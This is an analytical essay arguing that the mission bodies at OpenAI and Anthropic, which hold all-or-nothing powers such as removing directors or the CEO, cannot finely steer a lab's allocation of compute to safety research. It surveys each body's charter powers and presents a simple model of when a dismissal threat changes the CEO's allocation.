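# Why the power to fire a CEO cannot steer an AI lab's research portfolio

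## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

The board of directors of an AI company can dismiss the chief executive in one vote, though it rarely does. When the company's safety team wants more processors, it takes its request to a quarterly budget meeting, where managers weigh it against the requests of every other team. The board does not attend these meetings, but over a few years they do much to determine what the company learns about making its systems safe.

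Some AI companies have a body meant to hold them to a public mission. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, this is the board of a nonprofit. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their powers are mostly all-or-nothing: choosing directors, removing a chief executive officer (CEO), or blocking a specified action such as a merger. The claim is that such powers cannot steer a lab's research, because research changes course through many small decisions about how to divide people and machines among projects, and hardly any of these decisions would justify firing a CEO.

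In this claim, to "steer" a research portfolio means to adjust it by degrees, such as getting a tenth more for one line of research while keeping the same CEO. A body that picks the CEO does influence what the lab works on, since a CEO who cares about safety will probably fund more safety research. But if the claim is right, the body has no way to make these smaller adjustments.

### Who directs a company

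Anthropic described the usual chain of command in its 2023 announcement of the Trust. Stockholders (also called shareholders) own the company and can elect and remove its directors. The directors form the board, which selects the CEO and oversees the leadership team. The CEO and other leaders hire and manage the employees. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so the board has strong reasons to look after the stockholders' money and much weaker reasons to look after anyone else.

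A board usually meets a few times a year, and most of its outside members have other jobs. Between meetings, the CEO and lower-level managers run the company and decide which team gets the next ten hires.

One way to reduce stockholders' influence is to make the company a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. PBC status gives directors latitude, but it gives the public no way to hold them to the balance. Anthropic said in 2023 that PBC status was not enough for this reason, because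 directors may weigh the public interest but still answer only to stockholders.

### What a mission body is

A mission body is a board, foundation or trust with legal powers to hold a company to a stated public purpose, even against its investors' wishes. It makes some or all of the directors answer to someone other than the investors, which the PBC form does not do.

Anthropic's argument for creating its Long-Term Benefit Trust rests on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction brings to people who have no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain over what a company does to them, but the general public has no contract with an AI lab and so nothing to bargain with. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be unusually large while law and custom lagged behind the technology. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, give a similar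 account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They add that the founders thought safety and commercial success went together, because a lab could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The Trust was therefore never meant to restrain ordinary business. It is designed to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and who elect directors.

OpenAI came to its mission body by another road. Its founders started a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in control when the organisation later took money from investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that OpenAI never deliberately chose the arrangement for a firm with investors and cannot easily discard it, because Delaware and California regulate the nonprofit. They know of only one other company with investors and a mission body sharply at odds with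 them: Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which got an independent board to guard its "social mission" when the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. (Plenty of companies have a foundation as owner. Fried and Reiter set these aside because they either have no outside investors, as with Bosch, or have a mission that fits the investors' interests well, as with Novo Nordisk.)

Fried and Reiter, who are critics of mission bodies, argue that a founder who sets one up must believe that the company should serve society at large, that directors appointed by investors will not ensure this, and that a few people "answerable to nobody but themselves" can stand in for society. The usual complaint is that these guardians of the mission will do too little, which Fried and Reiter attribute to economic pressure. The company needs investors, partners and staff who hold shares, so the guardians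 give way. Their own complaint is that guardians may also do too much and wreck both the investment and the mission.

The claim about steering differs from both complaints because it concerns the power to fire the CEO, not the character or courage of the people who hold it. Trustees could be wise, independent and stubborn and still have no way to ask for a little more of one kind of research. If so, this would also help explain why the same sort of body can look passive for years and then reckless within a week.

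### What a research portfolio consists of

A lab's research portfolio is the division of its researchers, computing power and money among lines of research. One group trains the next large model. Others make the current models cheaper to run or better at writing software, or test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some do long-horizon safety research, meaning work with no near-term product benefit on how to control future, more capable systems. The interests of a mission body and a commercial manager are most likely to diverge over this last kind, because its costs fall in this quarter's budget while its value, if any, comes years later and largely to people outside the company.

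Compute, the processor time that a lab uses to train, test and run AI models, is the part of the portfolio that outsiders can see best, though not well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked through the figures for the first half of 2026:

| Use of compute at Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| All uses | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
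| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $640 million |
| Training, research and the company's own use of Claude (estimate, at least) | $5.93 billion |

This breakdown does not list safety research separately. The $5.93 billion includes it, along with the training of new commercial models and the staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also reports that customers want more compute than it has. So when a safety experiment gets a processor, a manager has to refuse that processor to another team or to paying customers. Even one per cent of that half-year's bill is about $90 million.

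Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware puts the deals listed in the filing at roughly $800 billion, most of them hard or impossible to cancel. Contracts of that size normally go before a board. Dividing the capacity among teams, by contrast, requires no contract and leaves no public record, and managers can change the division whenever a training run falls behind schedule or a product sells better than they expected.

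### Three versions of the claim

People who doubt that mission bodies can direct research may mean different things, and a distinction from economics helps most in separating them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Someone with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but will refrain when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things. Real authority therefore tends to go to whoever has the information.

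With that in hand, the claim can take any of these forms:

a. The legal version: mission bodies have no legal right over budgets.

b. The capacity version: they may have the right, but they lack the information and the staff to use it.

c. The threat version: even a credible threat of dismissal moves the allocation only slightly.

Charters, trust agreements and company law show that the legal version is false of some bodies. Aghion and Tirole observe that a corporation's directors have wide powers, whereas its shareholders have formal authority only over particular matters, such as mergers, charter changes and the election of directors. A mission body that is a governing board has the directors' wide powers. OpenAI's nonprofit board was such a body when it dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, and nothing in its role as a board kept it from putting the research budget on its agenda.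 Anthropic's Trust is closer to a shareholder. According to the prospectus, the Trust's special stock lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but otherwise gives it no vote on the matters that generally come before stockholders. On those terms, the trustees do not vote on a budget, but the directors they elect can. The legal version fits Ben & Jerry's best, because Unilever kept control of everything "operational" and "financial" and left the independent board the social mission and the integrity of the brand.

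loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the agreement governing the Trust is not public, so readers can establish only what the company has disclosed about the trustees' rights.

The capacity version needs different evidence, about what papers reach the directors, how long before the meeting they arrive, and whether anyone who works for the directors can check the figures. Aghion and Tirole explain why a board without such help will approve what it gets. In their model, a principal (here the board) faces several possible projects, at least one of which would be very bad for her, and she cannot tell them apart without making an effort to investigate. If she hasn't investigated, choosing for herself is a gamble. The subordinate's proposal is safer because he knows the options and his interests overlap at least partly with hers, so she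 rubber-stamps it. Overload and urgency make this more likely. They give the example of directors who first take an interest in the annual report when it arrives, by which time they can do little except accept it.

This problem seems hard to escape at an AI lab. Judging whether a safety team has too few processors means knowing what its experiments need, what other teams would do with the same machines, and how much of the stated need is exaggerated. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have long experience of large organisations, but neither job description suggests much time for auditing a compute schedule. However, Morley and colleagues report that the trustees may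 request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, subject to exceptions for matters such as customer confidentiality and clearly unreasonable expense. Whether this broad right yields real authority depends on how often the trustees use it and who reads the answers, neither of which can be learned from a lawyer's summary of the agreement.

The threat version of the claim is the most ambitious, and it addresses the mechanism that Anthropic's design relies on. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust was meant to work through incentives. Directors who owe their seats to it would have reason to weigh the public benefit, and they would make sure the company's leaders had reason to evaluate new models carefully for catastrophic risks. On this view, neither the Trust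 nor the directors need to sit in budget meetings, because managers know that the Trust can replace the directors and the directors can replace the CEO.

A defender of the threat version accepts every link in that chain but denies that the threat gives the board much influence over the research portfolio. Suppose a CEO gives long-horizon safety research five per cent of the lab's compute and the board would prefer eight. If dismissal is the only penalty available, and both sides know that three percentage points are not worth losing the CEO over, the threat will not change the allocation. It may still strongly deter something flagrant, such as closing the safety teams altogether.

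This version of the claim would also hold under better law and better information. A board with the right to set the budget, and with staff who understood it, could order the eight per cent. But it would still depend on managers to keep carrying out the order and to be honest about what counts as safety. If they stalled, the board would have to penalise them, and the size of the available penalties would matter again.

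The threat version can be tested by checking whether the allocation changes after the threat changes. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given Trust-appointed directors a majority of the board, which should have made the threat of firing a CEO on the mission's behalf more credible. Someone with quarterly figures for compute by line of research could look for a shift around that date. The figures in the prospectus are too coarse to show whether any safety team gained or lost resources, because they separate serving customers from nearly everything else.

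## What powers do the mission bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic hold on paper?

A threat of dismissal needs a legal right behind it, and those rights differ considerably between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's old nonprofit board could order almost anything inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation, which took over in October 2025, works through appointments and vetoes. Anthropic's trustees choose directors but cannot give the company orders, and some of the limits on those directors are in contracts that Anthropic had not published by spring 2026.

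### OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019 to 2025

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, investors put their money into a for-profit company, OpenAI LLC, which the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit ran. Fried and Reiter describe the directors' power as full control. Unlike the power of the Ben & Jerry's board, it covered the company's funds and personnel. This power matters most for a research portfolio because a board that directs funds and personnel can move researchers and processors between projects without threatening anybody.

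Investors could not replace these directors. The sitting directors chose new ones, and Microsoft had no board seat even when it held 49 per cent of the LLC's equity. Only a minority of the board could have any financial interest in the company. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no fiduciary duty (the legal duty of loyalty and care that directors normally owe) to increase profits for shareholders. Their obligation was to the nonprofit's mission, which was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is safe and benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

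A body in this position hardly needs a veto, because its directors could decide against a merger or a model release themselves and could vote to dismiss the CEO. They could also have reserved a share of compute for safety research.

Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's managers had to bring the board an annual budget or tell it how the teams divided the processors. An LLC's main governing document is its operating agreement, and OpenAI never had to file its agreement publicly. The board could have demanded both, but that right is weaker in practice than a requirement that managers submit a budget every year for approval, because directors must remember to use it.

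### The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control and left it with a "significant" shareholding. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on replacing the LLC, which capped investors' profits, with a company that had no cap.

The attorneys general of Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, and California, where OpenAI has large operations, had to approve any change that would take control away from the nonprofit. After conversations with both offices, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have done so in May 2025. The attorneys general allowed a revised version at the end of October, Delaware's in a statement of no objection and California's in a memorandum of understanding that set conditions. According to Fried and Reiter, the two officials insisted that the nonprofit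 remain the controlling stockholder and hold further rights as controller.

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of it and can do the following:

a. appoint and replace every director of the company;

b. block a change to the company's stated public benefit, which is identical to the Foundation's own mission;

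c. block certain major transactions, such as a merger or a sale of material assets;

d. intervene on safety and security through its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model.

Investors have one check on the Foundation, which is that holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors within twelve months. Such removals may embarrass the Foundation, but it keeps control because it still appoints the directors.

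None of the powers on the list concerns budgets. The old board ran the operating company itself, whereas the Foundation is a shareholder with unusually strong rights, and the company's own directors and managers allocate compute. This mattered less than it might seem in the spring of 2026, because every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board, so the same people could still ask for the research budget as company directors.

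Their legal duty depends on the role, though. They must serve only the mission as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must strike the three-way balance required of any PBC board. Neither the statute nor court rulings specify how to strike it. The company's charter makes an exception for "actions relating to safety and security", where directors must consider only the mission.

How broadly that phrase is read matters for research. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly an action relating to safety. Moving processors from long-horizon safety research to a product team might also be one, in which case the directors would have to ignore profit when deciding. On a narrower reading, the move is ordinary business, and they may give profit as much weight as they like. Either way, the duty applies to directors when they make a decision, but it does not oblige managers to bring decisions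 to them.

The overlap between the boards also weakens the vetoes. A veto protects the mission when the people who hold it disagree with the people who run the company. While the same people sit on both boards, the Foundation would mostly be vetoing its own members' choices. The vetoes could become more valuable if the Foundation later appointed outsiders to the company's board, but Fried and Reiter expect that those outsiders would feel less attached to the Foundation's mission and might give it less weight.

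Fried and Reiter point out that part of the value the company creates goes to the Foundation. Its directors decide which causes receive the money, so they lose some of their own influence whenever they give up profit for safety. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake.

The attorneys general make OpenAI's arrangement durable because they can act if the Foundation neglects its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political clout to do it well, and hardly anyone else could sue, since Delaware law gives the intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation no claim against its directors. The conditions in the October 2025 agreement could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure hinder a stock-market listing at a reasonable valuation.

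### The Trust's seats on Anthropic's board

The Trust's special Class T stock at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The Trust was to gain a second seat in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic reached both funding thresholds before those dates. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust elects four of them.

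In April 2026 those four were Vas Narasimhan, Reed Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix), the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The other three were her brother Dario Amodei, the CEO, Chris Liddell, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The majority appointed by the Trust therefore depends on a member of management. If Daniela Amodei voted with her brother, the Trust's other three appointees would be a minority.

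The Trust can apparently remove its own appointees at any time, with or without cause, though Fried and Reiter caution that the unpublished Trust Agreement might restrict this. It has no direct power over the CEO. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains from the company's prospectus that the Trust acts through the composition of the board. To dismiss Dario Amodei, the trustees would have to find four directors willing to vote for it, and if the present ones refused, replace them and wait for the new ones to act. This would take longer than a vote of OpenAI's old board did, and more people would have to agree that the dismissal was worth it.

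To prevent board packing, Anthropic's charter bars the company from changing the number of directors without the Trust's consent, unless it is adding seats and the Trust gets at least half of them. The Trust keeps its majority under this rule, but its share of seats can fall as the board grows, from three of five (60 per cent) to four of seven (57 per cent) and then five of nine (56 per cent).

Anthropic must give the Trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. The trustees cannot refuse consent, though in principle they could use the five days to replace directors who were about to approve a deal. Fried and Reiter are inconsistent about whether the Trust can veto a change of the company's purpose. They deny this in their text but list such a veto in one of their summary tables. The text seems more reliable because it rests on specific charter clauses, under which holders of Class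 T stock can vote only on electing directors and on protecting that right. But an amendment to a Delaware charter normally starts with the board, so four Trust appointees voting together could probably block a change of purpose there.

The trustees' best tool for learning about research is their right to request information, but how well they can use the answers depends on their backgrounds. The initial trustees of 2023 included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who could have judged a safety team's request for compute on its technical merits. By January 2026 only three of the five seats were filled. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced that month. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal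 Reserve, joined later. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given this membership.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and CEO. The Trust Agreement authorises the company, and groups of stockholders that have held enough equity for long enough, to enforce the Trust. At OpenAI, public officials have the equivalent enforcement role.

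### The 61 per cent rule

Under Anthropic's 2026 charter, a majority of four votes on the seven-member board may not be enough to settle some matters. These may need the approval of either at least 61 per cent of the directors then serving or the director elected by certain holders of preferred stock, the kind of stock that investors in private companies usually buy. That director is presumably Razavi.

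The Trust's four appointees make up 57.1 per cent of the seven-member board, one vote short of what the rule requires. Five directors would make up 71.4 per cent, so on any matter under the rule the appointees need either a fifth director or the consent of the preferred-stock director. Three appointees on the old five-member board would also have fallen short, because they would have made up exactly 60 per cent.

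The rule does not treat both sides of the board alike. Suppose that a matter under the rule also needs an ordinary majority of four:

| Directors voting in favour | Share of the board | Enough under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust's four appointees | 57% | No |
| The Trust's four appointees and any one other director | 71% | Yes |
| The three other directors and one Trust appointee | 57% | Yes, because the preferred-stock director is among them |

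So the directors whom the Trust did not choose can pass such a matter with the vote of one Trust appointee, who could be the company's president. The Trust's appointees cannot pass it on their own, even if they all agree.

Vacancies also matter, because the rule counts only directors serving at the time. When Kreps stepped down in May 2026, the Trust's appointees fell to three of six, too few even for an ordinary majority. If one of the other seats had emptied instead, the Trust's four appointees would have made up 67 per cent of the board and could have satisfied the rule alone. The Trust can therefore lose a good deal of power by being slow to fill a seat.

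The rule's effect depends on which matters it covers. Anthropic lists them in an Investors' Rights Agreement, which was not public in spring 2026. Fried and Reiter observe that the list could in theory cover every major decision, in which case the Trust's appointees could block decisions but not make them by themselves. If the list includes hiring and firing the CEO, the appointees cannot fire Dario Amodei by themselves, and the threat that Anthropic's design relies on is weaker than the board's composition suggests. If it includes the annual budget, they also cannot order a larger share for safety research by themselves. If it covers only a few matters such as share issues and loans, it restricts neither power.

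### The investor override

A second limit on the Trust is that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. Morley and colleagues also describe two ways to amend the terms with the trustees' consent. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

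In 2023, Anthropic justified the override by saying that the design was experimental and that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. The required supermajority was to rise as experience with the Trust accumulated and the technology became more powerful. Under an earlier version of the charter, one of two routes to an override required 75 per cent of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting stock. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described the supermajority needed to amend the Trust as unspecified.

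Critics on AI safety forums raised this issue in 2023 and 2024. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing the thresholds, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might together hold enough shares for a supermajority.

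The charter does protect the Trust's right to elect directors, so an ordinary majority of stockholders cannot vote it away. This answers the most extreme version of the criticism but not the rest, because, as Morley and colleagues explain, a single set of amendment procedures covers the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company, and those procedures include the override.

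Fried and Reiter favor the override but doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger, because some would agree with the trustees and others would fear the reaction of the public or the government. They still expect it to deter trustees and directors from acting unreasonably. This seems plausible, but investors would judge what is unreasonable, and many of them might object to dismissing a successful CEO over safety. A supermajority of stockholders would hardly act over a slightly larger compute allowance for a safety team. The override therefore most constrains the trustees' drastic power to have a CEO dismissed, which is also the only power they have over a CEO.

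### What a stock-market listing would change

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and a public one in the autumn. The new terms are part of the planned listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* notes that no shares can be sold until the registration takes effect.

The prospectus leaves in place the Trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the board, but it changes who holds the other votes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company called Founder LLC will own one Class F share carrying 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general stockholder matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast it, with one vote each, so four of them can outvote all the public investors together. General stockholder matters include the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the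 founders will in effect pick the rest of the board.

Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon are to hold Class N shares, which have no general vote, so the two companies look much less able to end the Trust than critics feared in 2024. The founders look more able to do so than before. Thezvi reads the filing as allowing them to overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, who will get shares that vote only on special matters. Earlier, the founders were more of a safeguard for the Trust, because their stakes of slightly under two per cent each might together have kept other investors from reaching a high threshold for an override.

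The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the founders, who include the CEO and the president, as close-knit executives at the core of the company's operations. If thezvi is right, the managers whom the Trust is meant to watch will have a large part in deciding whether it survives. They created the Trust and may well value it, but trustees who want to press them over a research budget will know that they can vote on its survival.

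The 61 per cent rule may end when the company goes public. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock at that point, and all five share classes in the prospectus are common stock, so no preferred holders would remain to elect the director on whom the rule partly depends. Without the rule, the Trust's appointees would have more power, since four of seven votes would be enough for any board decision.

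The founders' share will eventually lapse. According to The Standard, once most of the founders have left, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Such boards change slowly, which protects them from hostile bidders. Thezvi expects the Trust to run the company then.

### The powers compared

The table separates rights that the trustees or the Foundation hold themselves from rights that only the directors they appoint can use, because the first kind is more useful to the trustees and the Foundation.

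| Power | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019–2025 | OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Anthropic's Trust, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | Documented: sitting directors chose new ones | Documented: all company directors | Documented: four of seven |
| Remove directors | Documented | Documented: any company director | Documented for its own appointees; any limits in the Trust Agreement are undisclosed |
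| Remove the CEO | Documented | Absent for the Foundation itself; documented for the company directors it appoints | Absent for the trustees; undisclosed whether their four appointees can do it alone |
| Veto | Documented, as part of full control | Documented: change of purpose, some major transactions, model releases | Absent for transactions; sources conflict on a change of purpose |
| Receive information | Documented only as part of full control; reporting terms undisclosed | Documented indirectly: its directors also sit on the company's board | Documented: information on request, with exceptions, and five days' notice of some transactions |
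| Approve budgets | Documented, as part of control over funds and staff | Absent as a separate right; its directors can do it as the company's board | Absent for the trustees; undisclosed whether the 61 per cent rule limits their appointees |

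## Why does the threat of dismissal leave research allocation largely to the CEO?

The right to dismiss a CEO affects the research budget only if the CEO believes the mission body might use it. A dismissal is disruptive and may fail, and even if it succeeds, the budget passes to a successor with their own views on it. The small model below calculates how much these obstacles weaken the threat. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any real lab.

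### A model of the dismissal threshold

Suppose a mission body wants 20 per cent of a lab's compute to go to long-horizon safety research, and the CEO prefers 2 per cent. The body can dismiss the CEO but cannot influence the split in any other way. Its decision depends on four quantities:

- *a* is the share that the CEO gives to this research.
- *r* is the share that a successor would give, here 12 per cent. A successor may care more about safety but would face the same competitors, customers and investors.
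- *p* is the probability that a dismissal sticks, here 0.5. Sam Altman was back as OpenAI's CEO within days of his dismissal in November 2023, so a board cannot take success for granted.
- *C* is the cost of attempting a dismissal, here 4. It covers everything the body expects to lose by trying, such as departing staff or a delayed product.

The unit of cost is one percentage point of compute for this research, so a cost of 4 means that the body would give up four points to avoid the upheaval.

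If the body does nothing, it gets *a*. If it attempts a dismissal, it gets *r* with probability *p*, keeps *a* otherwise, and pays *C* in both cases. The attempt is worth *pr* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *C*, which is more than *a* when

*p*(*r* − *a*) > *C*.

The left side is the improvement a successor would bring, multiplied by the chance of getting one. Rearranging gives *a* < *r* − *C*/*p*. With the assumed numbers, the right side is 12 − 4/0.5 = 4, so the dismissal threshold is 4 per cent. A CEO who gave 3 per cent would risk dismissal, because the expected gain from an attempt (0.5 × 9 = 4.5) would exceed the cost of 4. At 4 per cent, the expected gain only equals the cost, so the body has no reason to act.

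A CEO who knows these numbers will give the safety researchers 4 per cent of the compute and no more. The threat has doubled their compute, which is worth having, but closed only 2 of the 18 percentage points between the CEO's preferred share and the body's.

A CEO can safely give *C*/*p* points less than a likely successor would, here 8 points. Each one-unit rise in the cost *C* widens this gap by two points. When *C* is 5, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, which the CEO would have given anyway, and when *C* is 6 it falls to zero. The threat therefore does not change the CEO's allocation once *C* reaches 5, even though the body's legal power is unchanged.

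| Assumptions | Dismissal threshold | What the CEO gives |
|---|---|---|
| As above (*r* = 12, *p* = 0.5, *C* = 4) | 4% | 4% |
| Cost rises to 6 | 0% | 2% |
| Chance of success falls to 0.4 | 2% | 2% |
| Success is certain | 8% | 8% |
| Cost falls to 2 | 8% | 8% |
| An attempt costs nothing | 12% | 12% |
| A successor would give the full 20% | 12% | 12% |

The threshold can never exceed *r*, since *C*/*p* cannot be negative. Even if *C* were zero and firing were certain to succeed, the body would not dismiss a CEO who gave 13 per cent, because the successor would give 12. The body would have no way to get the 20 per cent it wants. A successor who fully shared the body's wishes would raise the threshold, but only to 12 per cent with the original *C* and *p*.

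The formula does not include the CEO's fear of losing the job. A dismissal might ruin the CEO's career, but this gives the body no extra influence if both sides know that the body would rather keep the CEO than accept the downsides of a dismissal.

The model assumes that a CEO who survives an attempt leaves the allocation alone, which favours the body. If the survivor instead retaliates by cutting this research to nothing, an attempt is worth *pr* − *C* = 6 − 4 = 2. The body would then try to fire only a CEO who gave less than 2 per cent, so the threat again doesn't raise the allocation above what the CEO prefers. The result depends heavily on the chance of success, which may well be lower at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI, because Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors who might refuse.

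Counting every percentage point equally is another simplification. The first few points probably matter most, since a research team with almost no compute cannot run experiments. If so, the body would be more willing to fire the CEO over a share near zero and less willing to do so over the difference between 8 and 12 per cent.

### When the body cannot measure the share exactly

So far we have assumed that the body knows the true share. In practice it would rely on estimates, most of them prepared by managers. Suppose its estimate could be off by up to two percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

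A cautious body will fire the CEO only when it is certain that the true share is below 4 per cent. Its estimate can be off by 2 percentage points in either direction, so the estimate has to be under 2 per cent. If the CEO gives 2 per cent, the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the body misses the shortfall half the time. If the CEO gives 3 per cent, it misses the shortfall three times out of four. If attempts to dismiss the CEO succeed half the time, a CEO who gives 2 per cent has a one in four chance of losing the job. Some CEOs would still give 4 per cent to be safe, but others would take the chance.

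A bolder body could act on any estimate below 4 per cent. It would then move to dismiss every CEO who gave 2 per cent, but a quarter of the time it would also move to dismiss a CEO who gave 5 per cent. It would regret the second kind of dismissal, because it would lose 4 by replacing that CEO for an expected gain of only 3.5.

Better figures would reduce both errors and make the existing threat enforceable. With a margin of one point instead of two, the cautious body would catch a true 2 per cent every time. But the threshold would stay at 4 per cent. Getting the CEO to give 6 or 10 per cent would require a lower cost, better odds or a more sympathetic successor.

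### What a threshold on the total leaves open

A threshold on the total share of compute does not determine which projects receive it. Suppose the body asks for 4 per cent for safety research and wants all of it to go to long-horizon research. The CEO could meet the threshold by giving long-horizon research 2 per cent and counting another 2 per cent spent on making current chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Customers want that work anyway, and many people would honestly call it safety research.

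Even if everyone agrees on the label, someone still has to choose the projects. Suppose the body thinks the whole 4 per cent is going to the wrong experiments, and the available successor would spend the same total well. Replacing the CEO would then bring an expected gain of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and a loss of 4, so even complete disagreement about the research programme would not justify a dismissal under these assumptions.

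The body could count only the compute it considers well spent. A CEO who wanted to keep the job would then have to supply four useful points, which would be a real improvement. But the body would have to evaluate every project to check this, and the CEO could still choose any combination that reached four. Once the total was acceptable, the threat of dismissal would not help the trustees get one more team to study how models might deceive their overseers, even if they thought it was needed.

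### Threats that work without being used

As defenders of mission bodies can point out, a threat of dismissal can influence a CEO without being carried out. In the model, the threat leads the CEO to raise the share from 2 to 4 per cent, and no dismissal takes place. A long period without dismissals is therefore not evidence for or against the power's effectiveness, since a CEO who faces no credible threat also keeps the job.

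The reply becomes stronger if the CEO is unsure what the body would do. Suppose the CEO thinks the body's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If it is 2, the threshold is 8 per cent, and if it is 6, there is no effective threat. Giving 2 per cent now carries a one in four chance of dismissal, because the body would act half the time and succeed in half of those cases. Giving 8 per cent removes the risk. Many CEOs would choose 8, twice what the same body could get if everyone knew its cost was 4. This uncertainty shrinks over time, though, because a CEO who tries 6 per cent one quarter and keeps the job learns something about the body's cost.

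A public promise might help too, such as one to fire any CEO who gives less than 10 per cent. If the CEO gives just under 10 per cent, an attempted dismissal brings an expected gain of about 1 and a loss of 4, so the body will back down unless doing so would lose it more than 3 units of reputation. With enough reputation at stake, a promise could even enforce a share above *r*, but it would then commit the body to a dismissal that made the allocation worse. Trustees may hesitate to make such a promise about research whose needs they cannot predict.

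Patience also matters, because the cost of a dismissal comes once, while a better allocation can last for years. If the successor is likely to stay twice as long as the body first assumed, each percentage point is worth twice as much. The cost then falls from 4 to 2 in the model's units, and the threshold rises to 8 per cent.

So the threat of dismissal can deter a CEO who is easy to replace and whose breaches the board can see. Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of how often both conditions hold.

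*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) estimates how expensive boards think it is to fire a CEO. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Taylor worked, he took CEO departures between 1970 and 2006 from the annual *Forbes* lists of executive pay and used newspaper reports to identify the firings. Large American companies fired about 2 per cent of their CEOs a year. Taylor then modelled a board that gradually learns how able its CEO is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against the cost. To explain so few firings, he had to assume that boards acted as if each one cost the company about $1.3 billion, although severance pay, search fees and disruption came to only about $300 million.

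Taylor attributes the other $1 billion to the directors themselves, who dislike the stress of a dismissal, may lose a friend or business ally, and may prefer a CEO they are comfortable with. He estimates that boards would fire 13 per cent of CEOs a year without this personal reluctance. His July 2010 summary puts the perceived cost at "at least $200 million", so the exact amount deserves little weight. In both accounts, most of the cost is not a real cost to shareholders.

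For a mission body, *C* therefore includes the trustees' and directors' own discomfort. A body whose members dread a public fight with the CEO has a low threshold even if the lab could easily replace him or her. But Taylor found almost no such reluctance in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors of famous companies care more about their public reputations. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic are at least as visible, so their members may be less reluctant than ordinary directors, even though the real damage from a dismissal could be much greater.

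Independence from investors might also help a board. *Governance and CEO Turnover*, by Fisman and colleagues, found evidence that limiting shareholders' power over a board can improve its decisions about firing the CEO. Mission bodies are more independent of investors than most companies' boards are. This independence protects directors who want to act against investors' wishes, but it cannot stop valuable employees from leaving with the CEO.

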